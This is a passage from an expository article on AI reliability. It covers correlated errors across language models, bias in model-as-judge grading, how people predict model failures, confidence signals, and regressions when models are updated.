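*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

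The 87% may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' rate of 0.60, which counts matching pairs of models. If four of five failing models choose the same wrong option, 80% of them have made the most common mistake, but only six of the ten possible pairs (60%) match.

The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote, at 84%, beat 11 of them. It lost to Gemini, the best model, partly because weaker models could outvote it. If 15 models with that average accuracy made independent errors, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of the questions. The gap between 98% and 84% is better evidence of shared errors than the vote's loss to Gemini.

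A few questions were impossible to answer fairly. Some asked about a document the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". But only 27 of the 305 questions were answered correctly by three or fewer models, so flawed questions cannot explain the whole gap.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the models collectively know the answers, but that goes too far. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would score well even if every model were guessing.

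Kohli expresses the loss from shared errors as a number of effective votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the nine models, φ was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.44 within a developer and 0.39 across developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

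Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items, but the calculation favors people. It draws ten labels per item from the pooled answers of 100 people, which breaks up any habits of individual annotators, and it scores those labels against the majority answer of the same 100 people.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. On one set of questions in *Shared Item-Level Error*, averaging the estimates of 15 models did not reduce their bias at all. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias to about a quarter of its original size.

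### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. If the grading model compares those answers with its own, it will mark a wrong answer as correct whenever both models gave the same one.

Suppose a judge model grades another model by accepting answers that match its own. Of 1,000 questions, the judge answers 800 correctly and the other model 600. Both are right on 550 and both are wrong on 150. The judge wrongly rejects the 50 answers that only the other model got right. If their wrong answers match on a third of the 150 questions they both miss, the judge also wrongly accepts 50 answers, so the two errors cancel and the estimated accuracy is the true 60%. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those questions, the judge wrongly accepts 90 and the estimate rises to 64%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated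 models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often greatest for models from the judge's own developer.

Goel and colleagues found the same bias when nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Among models of equal accuracy, those more similar to the judge received higher scores, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

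### Employers with different models

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real resumes and job descriptions. Models scored how well each applicant fit a job, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the employers used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one model but still far more than with random ranking.

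Not all of these rejections are mistakes, because some resumes may fit the job poorly. The team compared the models' scores with ratings by people, and the errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.65. As with the forecasts, part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the human ratings, which affect the measured errors of both models.

Shared errors also do not always harm applicants or employers overall. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favored applicants could choose among several offers. Employers hired the best-rated applicants most often when they used the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed the overlap in their errors.

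## Can a model's errors be predicted before they happen?

A second model often fails to expose the first one's mistakes, so users would benefit from knowing beforehand which answers to distrust. The known causes of errors are only a rough guide. In Gans's model, for instance, errors lie in the gaps between known points, but users cannot see where the gaps in the training data are. People have to guess from the question or from the model's earlier answers. A computer can instead calculate a score for each answer from the model's stated confidence, the agreement among repeated attempts or the demands of the task.

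### Are questions that look hard to people hard for models?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The newest was GPT-4, from 2023, so the results are dated, but later studies address most of the same claims. The models added numbers, unscrambled words, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and reworked information, such as extracting the domain from an email address. People estimated how likely an average person would be to fail at such tasks, and the team used these estimates to rate every item's difficulty for humans from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word about 97. The team worded each item in 15 ways. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and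 avoidant (refusals, excuses and text that does not answer the question).

Models' accuracy fell as questions became harder for humans. The degree to which this happens is called difficulty concordance. It would be perfect if a model answered every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and got none right beyond it.

Newer models still do worse on what people find hard. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked scientists and 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the results of recent experiments. The models were right more often on the questions the scientists rated easier. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences of increasing complexity. Without extended reasoning, Claude correctly answered 99% of the easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences and 88% of those about sentences one level more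 complex. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy on hard questions about the most complex plausible sentences from 18% to 59%.

The trend is less useful for predicting whether a model will get a single question wrong. Zhou and colleagues sorted the items into 30 groups by difficulty and compared the groups' average accuracies, which smooths out differences between individual items. Their items also varied widely in difficulty, from one-digit to 100-digit additions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and found no relation between the share of people who failed a problem and ChatGPT 3.5's success on it. LeGris and colleagues' puzzles showed a weak relation, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Human difficulty can thus predict that a model will do worse on an enormous sum than on a trivial one, but it may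 not show which of two school problems the model will get wrong.

Models are sometimes more likely to get an easier question wrong than a harder one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* changed well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail on the trivial versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorized the originals.

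#### Is any level of difficulty safe?

Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which users could fully rely on a model. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, although it answered science questions of up to medium difficulty almost perfectly.

By early 2025, leading models seemed reliable on a few narrow kinds of problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from popular tests and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test, except for a few sets of very simple mathematics problems. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model never makes mistakes, since a model that answers 150 questions correctly could still have an error rate of 2%.

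The models Zhou and colleagues tested also seldom declined to answer questions they were likely to get wrong. Fine-tuning them to follow instructions made them more accurate, but it replaced avoidant answers with incorrect ones. Suppose a base model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and produces irrelevant text for the other 50. After fine-tuning, it answers 50 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and avoids 5. Its accuracy has more than doubled, but the user now receives 45 wrong answers instead of 30. Much of the base models' avoidance was nonsensical text rather than caution, but a user can recognize such text at once, without the checking that a plausible wrong answer requires.

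Unjustified certainty remains common. In Sehwag and colleagues' study, a language model classified the errors and labeled an average of 44% of the wrong predictions as unjustifiably certain. The test asked for a prediction every time, so it does not show how often the tested models would decline to make one if they could.

Human checkers did not make up for the models' lack of caution. Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct, and let them say they were unsure. The participants often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, even though they could tell the questions were hard. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple.

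#### Small changes of wording

The wording of a question can determine whether a model gets it right. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". Fine-tuned models were less sensitive to wording than base models, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

Models still sometimes fail to follow an instruction when it is changed slightly, but less often than they used to. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) scored models on whether they still followed an instruction after such changes, and newer models and reasoning models generally did better. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 71.0, compared with 57.1 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, its predecessor of the same size.

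People are sensitive to wording too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, changing one word in a question about cause and effect raised or lowered the accuracy of both models and people. For both, success on one question therefore imperfectly predicts success on a similar one.

### What do people infer from a model's answers?

Users nevertheless have to draw such inferences, because nobody can test a model on every question in advance. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function:

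b(x | x′, f)

This is the probability that a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier estimate, b(x | f), gives the change in belief:

change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

To measure this, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people kept their original estimate. The team therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those.

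People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given the text of the two questions and whether the model had answered the first one correctly, BERT predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether people would change their estimate. It predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

People's inferences about what a model will get right can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position a soccer player called Claire held after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer an almost identical question about Alice, but it got that question wrong.

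#### When a better model does worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how people's assumptions about what a model can do can make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users of the arithmetic model soon discover its limits and ask it only for arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Users of the more capable model see it solve multivariable problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they ask equally often about the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

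Whether this makes it the worse model depends on how much harm a mistake does. With 100 questions in each subject, the more capable model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the arithmetic model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. Both have the same net value if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and the arithmetic model is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

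To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored the match between people's expectations and a model's results. For each question,

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right and α is the weight of a wrong answer compared with a right one. They averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. A user who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when both outcomes count equally, and 99% when a wrong answer counts 99 times as much.

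| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

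The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, almost the whole score comes from the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would, on average, have given it a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. For Alpaca, a far weaker model, they would have given about 61%. The calculation also relies on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs after a single answer, and on 500 sampled pairs of questions. It gives stronger support for the claim that people's expectations fail to separate GPT-4's errors from its successes than for the claim that they separate them less well for GPT-4 than for small models.

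#### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute these inferences to what they call human projection, the assumption that a task which is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. Under this assumption, a failure on an easy task suggests very low ability, and a success on a hard one suggests high ability.

They tested this with the school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people 67%, but ChatGPT did relatively badly on those that people found easy. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. They expected both to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT. In fact, ChatGPT's results did not depend on how hard people found the problem. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

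Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. On problems marked blue, the person was right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On problems marked green, which people find hard, the person was right 23% of the time and the AI 66%. The best policy was to choose the person for blue and the AI for green, which gives 72% correct answers if there are equally many of each, compared with 66% for the AI alone. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up with the best policy and 34% always chose the AI. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% always chose the AI.

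Projection can also discourage people from using a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about raising children. The mistakes were all about equally useless as answers, but some were easier to understand. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than an answer about baby food. When parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more understandable ones.

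A more recent experiment did not find this pattern in people's willingness to use an AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

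Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Their participants watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and then saw a summary, whereas those in Dreyfuss and Raux's study saw one result at a time. Without such an overview, people may keep relying on a general impression. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

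### Can people learn where a model fails?

People can sometimes predict what a complex system will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People predicted even algorithms based on language models accurately if the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. If any of these conditions was not met, they did little better than guessing, even when the algorithm only counted words.

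People are unlikely to foresee a model's errors on easy tasks without help, because a person would not make them. A short description such as "this model is bad at problems with fractions" might help, if the errors fit one. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of questions on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. On school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a description of that group would leave most of GPT-4o's errors unexplained.

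Finding the groups automatically is harder when nobody has sorted the questions. The simplest method worked best. The team gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. On a scale from 1 to 5, its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5 for how well they matched the known groups. A more elaborate method, which sorts questions into clusters first, never scored above 3.25. An earlier study had used that method to teach people about GPT-3.5-turbo's failures and found that this didn't make them more accurate when working with the model.

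Stringham and colleagues repeated the lesson from that study but measured whether it helped people anticipate the model's failures. Twenty participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, took the lesson and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved. The gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. The earlier study could have missed such a gain, because people who know that a model will fail may still not know the right answer.

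The lesson also made participants worse at anticipating the model's failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% for global facts. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Everyone took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, so part of the overall gain may come from having more time to think. The lesson is specific to GPT-3.5-turbo, so a new model would need a new lesson.

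### Calibration and discrimination

People can use a score calculated for each answer without learning anything about the model, but the score may need good calibration, good discrimination or both, depending on its use. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this by how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

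Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gets 95% of the 700 easier questions right and 45% of the 300 harder ones. Three programs each assign a confidence to every answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers with the same confidence.

| Program | Confidence on the 700 | Confidence on the 300 | Calibration error | AUROC |
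|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence for all | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted to the question | 95% | 45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The program that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. With the overconfident program, a user who checks the 300 answers with the lower score will find 165 of the 200 errors. Its calibration is also easy to fix, since past results would show that answers scored 90% are right only 45% of the time. No such adjustment can help the first program, because it gives every answer the same score. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to someone choosing which answers to check, or choosing between a person's answer and a model's by their confidence.

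### Confidence and agreement

The simplest score is the model's stated confidence. Another is self-consistency, the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer. In a July 2026 audit, Ding examined 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students ran each question 50 times.

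Agreement was a weak sign that the majority answer was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 across combinations of model, instructions and test. The table gives results for GPQA, including a smaller check on Claude models with 48 questions and ten attempts at each.

| Model | Wrong, all majority answers | Wrong when at least 80% of attempts agree | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 36% | 0.35 |
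| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% | 0.44 |

In both families, agreement predicted errors less well for the top model than for the mid-sized one. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and Opus 4.7 on 88%. When most answers have high agreement, agreement can separate few of the errors from the correct answers. Accepting only GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points.

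Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them. Reordering the options between attempts would therefore test the stability of a model's answer better than repeating the question unchanged.

Wrong reference answers may also make the signal look worse than it is. Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabeled. Opus 4.7's accuracy of 58% is surprisingly low for such a recent model, which makes this more plausible. The main part of the audit excludes models trained to reason before answering.

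#### How do the other signals compare?

Ding compared self-consistency with two other scores on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for the confidence the model stated as a number, and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to the word "True" when judging its own answer. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. An average of the three rankings had the lowest calibration error, 0.13, but separated correct answers from incorrect ones no better than self-consistency alone.

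Stated confidence was almost useless for predicting errors on AIME, because the program could read a confidence value for only 3 of 50 problems and the values hardly varied. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports on research in which models, including GPT-5, were barely better than chance at predicting which tasks they would fail. Schneier and Sanders's claim that a language model is as confident when wrong as when right is too strong for GPQA, but close to right.

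Agreement between models from different companies can be a better sign that an answer is correct than one model's agreement with itself, even though the models share some errors. GPT-4.1 and each of the Claude models gave the same majority answer on 48% to 63% of 46 questions, which is 22 to 29 questions. Six of the answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Opus 4.7 were wrong, so the error rate was between 21% and 27%, well below the rate for either model alone. With Sonnet 4.6 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, ten shared answers were wrong, or 34% to 45%. There are too few questions to rank the pairs.

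Self-consistency is more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped repeating a question once the answers had clearly converged, which cut the average number of attempts from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors. Passing questions with low agreement to a larger model worked badly because the larger model was no more accurate on them. The best version of this scheme was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1-mini.

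### Predicting success from the demands of a task

All these scores require the model to answer first. A separate program, called an assessor, can instead learn from a model's past results to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question. Many assessors work from numerical summaries of a question's text, and they tend to do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built an assessor that works from what a task demands. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of difficulty. The method, ADeLe, has three steps:

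1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding of other minds. Zero means that the question makes no such demand, and the top level is open-ended.
2. The model under study answers a set of 16,108 questions with known ratings.
3. The assessor learns which combinations of demands the model can meet, and uses the ratings of a new question to estimate the chance of success.

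For example, suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. Comparing the levels this way predicts the likely failure and shows which ability is too low.

Some of the scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One measures volume, since ten simple additions give a model more chances to make a mistake than one addition does. Another measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have seen a common question in training. The assessor also receives a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, which is low for multiple-choice questions.

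The assessor's predictions had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.02 on kinds of task that were new to it. It did better than assessors based on text summaries or fine-tuned language models, especially on unfamiliar tasks. A program that always predicts a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5, however well calibrated it is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on AIME does not show whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

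An assessor with an AUROC of 0.81, given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, still ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. The 63 tasks in the study also come from existing tests, where questions are complete and have definite answers. People's everyday requests are often incomplete and have no definite answer, so ADeLe's accuracy on them could be lower.

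### Experts against models

Sehwag and colleagues compared human and machine predictors directly. Their 405 questions describe real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry that were published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results. The researchers also switched off web search. Experts answered questions in their own subfields, and both experts and models rated their confidence, the difficulty of each question and how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment.

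Experts and models were about equally accurate, at about 20% for experts and between 14% and 26% for models. But the experts' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility or confidence they reported.

The experts' ratings also predicted the models' results, but the models' own ratings did not. The questions therefore contained clues to their difficulty that were missing from the models' ratings. Some of these clues may be simple, such as the question's format. Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, so experts who rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible would have partly predicted the models' results.

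Expert ratings can identify only a limited number of trustworthy answers. If experts were right on 80% of the questions they rated most feasible, at least 5% of the others and 20% overall, then the most feasible group made up at most about a fifth of the questions. For most of these experiments, the ratings were useful only as a warning that the experts' own answers would probably be wrong.

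## Why does an updated model fail on inputs the old one got right?

When a developer replaces a model with a new version, what users have learned about its errors may no longer be true. The new version usually makes fewer errors, but some of them are on inputs that the old version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these inputs negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. A positive flip is an input that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. The negative flip rate is the fraction of all tested inputs that are negative flips.

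Suppose the old model gets 8,000 of 10,000 inputs right and the new one gets 8,200 right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 7,600 | 400 |
| **Old model wrong** | 600 | 1,400 |

The update raises accuracy by two percentage points, a net gain of 200 correct answers on 10,000 inputs, but it also causes 400 new failures, a negative flip rate of 4%. The same gain in accuracy could have come with anywhere from zero to 1,800 negative flips.

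Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also calculate the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which users would not have met if the developer had kept the old model. Here that share is 400 out of 1,800, or about 22%.

If the two versions made independent errors, the new one would fail on 18% of the inputs the old one got right, and the negative flip rate would be 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%. Yan and colleagues divide the actual rate by this figure to compare updates at different levels of accuracy. In the example, this gives 4 / 14.4, or 28%, so the two versions share far more errors than independent models would.

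### Many models fit the same data

Training lowers a model's average error on the training examples, but it doesn't determine which inputs the model still gets wrong, because very many settings of the weights give about the same average. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both controlled by a number called the random seed. Two runs on the same data with different seeds therefore end with different weights. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, where only the first copy was right, replacing it with the second adds errors on about 5% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

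In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained several networks to tell Labradors from French bulldogs. Each network gives a photograph one score per breed and predicts the breed with the higher score. The decision boundary is where the two scores are equal. Suppose the old network places a photograph of a Labrador near this boundary, with 5.1 points for "Labrador" and 4.9 for "French bulldog". If retraining with a new random seed moves each score by a few tenths, the new network may predict "French bulldog".

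Many of the flips were borderline cases like this one. Others were far from the old network's boundary and flipped because retraining changed their scores a lot, so an update can lose even clear-cut correct answers. The new wrong answer is rarely arbitrary, though. When one network misclassified an ImageNet image, the network that got it right tended to rank that wrong class high among the 1,000 classes.

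If chance in training causes flips, averaging the scores of many retrained copies should remove them, because the variance of an average of m copies is 1/m of the variance of a single copy. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 256 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, and the scores shifted about as much as the theory predicts. Two very large groups of the same design have almost no flips between them. Between groups of different designs, the flip rate falls as the groups grow but levels off above zero. Flips therefore come partly from chance and partly from the change of design.

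#### Language models and the random seed

Language models retrained with a new seed also change many of their answers. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes, ten times each. Nearly all the runs had similar accuracy, but the agreement between their answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.5. The largest model had 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when they saw the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

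Fine-tuning adds its own variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, two runs gave the same answer 98% of the time. On COPA, where the task is to choose the likelier of two causes or effects, they agreed 68% of the time. The runs averaged 73% accuracy on COPA, so independent errors would have produced about 60% agreement. COPA has little training data, so the random seed affects the result more.

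### How many inputs flip in an ordinary update?

Yan and colleagues also measured more realistic updates of ImageNet classifiers. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 21% |
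| Larger network of similar design | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% | 19% |
| Larger network of different design | 30.2% | 22.9% | 4.0% | 18% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 17% |

Retraining the same network caused more flips than any of the improvements did. Many of the flips in an ordinary upgrade may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from the new design or data. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights still had a negative flip rate of 7.8% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

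More training data can raise both a model's accuracy and its negative flip rate, the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) added labeled images in rounds and retrained a classifier after each round. Accuracy kept rising. The negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, but rose on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100. It also fell when they cut CIFAR-100 down to 5 or 20 categories. They attribute the rise to having few examples of each category when there are many categories, so that every new batch moves the boundaries between categories further.

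Negative flips, where the new model gets wrong an input the old one got right, are more common when an update adds categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) found negative flip rates of 9.2% on ImageNet and 14.0% on CIFAR-100 after such updates. More categories leave less room between the boundaries, so smaller shifts are enough to change an image's label. Some flips also happen because the task is harder, since the new model has more wrong labels to choose from. Its accuracy on the old categories fell on both datasets.

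Cai and colleagues tested parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence. Moving a parser that turns voice assistant requests into commands to a larger pre-trained model raised the share of perfectly parsed requests by 1.3 percentage points, but 3.3% of requests went from right to wrong. Those requests made up a quarter of the new parser's errors. Across all the updates they tested, including those that changed only the random seed, between 10% and 29% of the new parser's errors were on inputs the old one had got right.

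### Regressions between language model releases

A new release of a language model usually changes both the training data and the fine-tuning, and often the design too. Outsiders can't retrain the model with a different random seed to find out how much of the difference is due to chance, but they can count the answers that flip between right and wrong.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one of their examples, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which counts one weekday instead of five.

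Sheng and Lu tested whether the flips were questions on which the old model had low confidence. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, they mostly were. For the five updates between models of similar ability, the old model's low confidence predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing, although each update had only 10 to 17 flips. One wrong line can break a program, so the model's average confidence across the whole program may reveal little about whether it works.

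Their study used one answer per question from each version, generated without randomness. In everyday use, answers vary, so a difference due to chance can look like a regression if each version is run only once. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, running it twice will produce a right answer followed by a wrong one a quarter of the time.

Repeating each question reduces this problem, but ten repetitions may be too few. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 15.3% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 12.7% reliably harder. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the figures were 11.0% and 10.3%. But Cacioli's threshold is lenient, because it counts a change of at least two answers in ten as reliable. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers from it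 will differ by at least that much about half the time. This is less of a concern for the Qwen result, where the typical change was nine answers in ten.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied a stricter test to recent commercial models. In July and August 2026 they put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. To check the procedure, they shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, and it flagged no questions in at least 950 of the shuffles.

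| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
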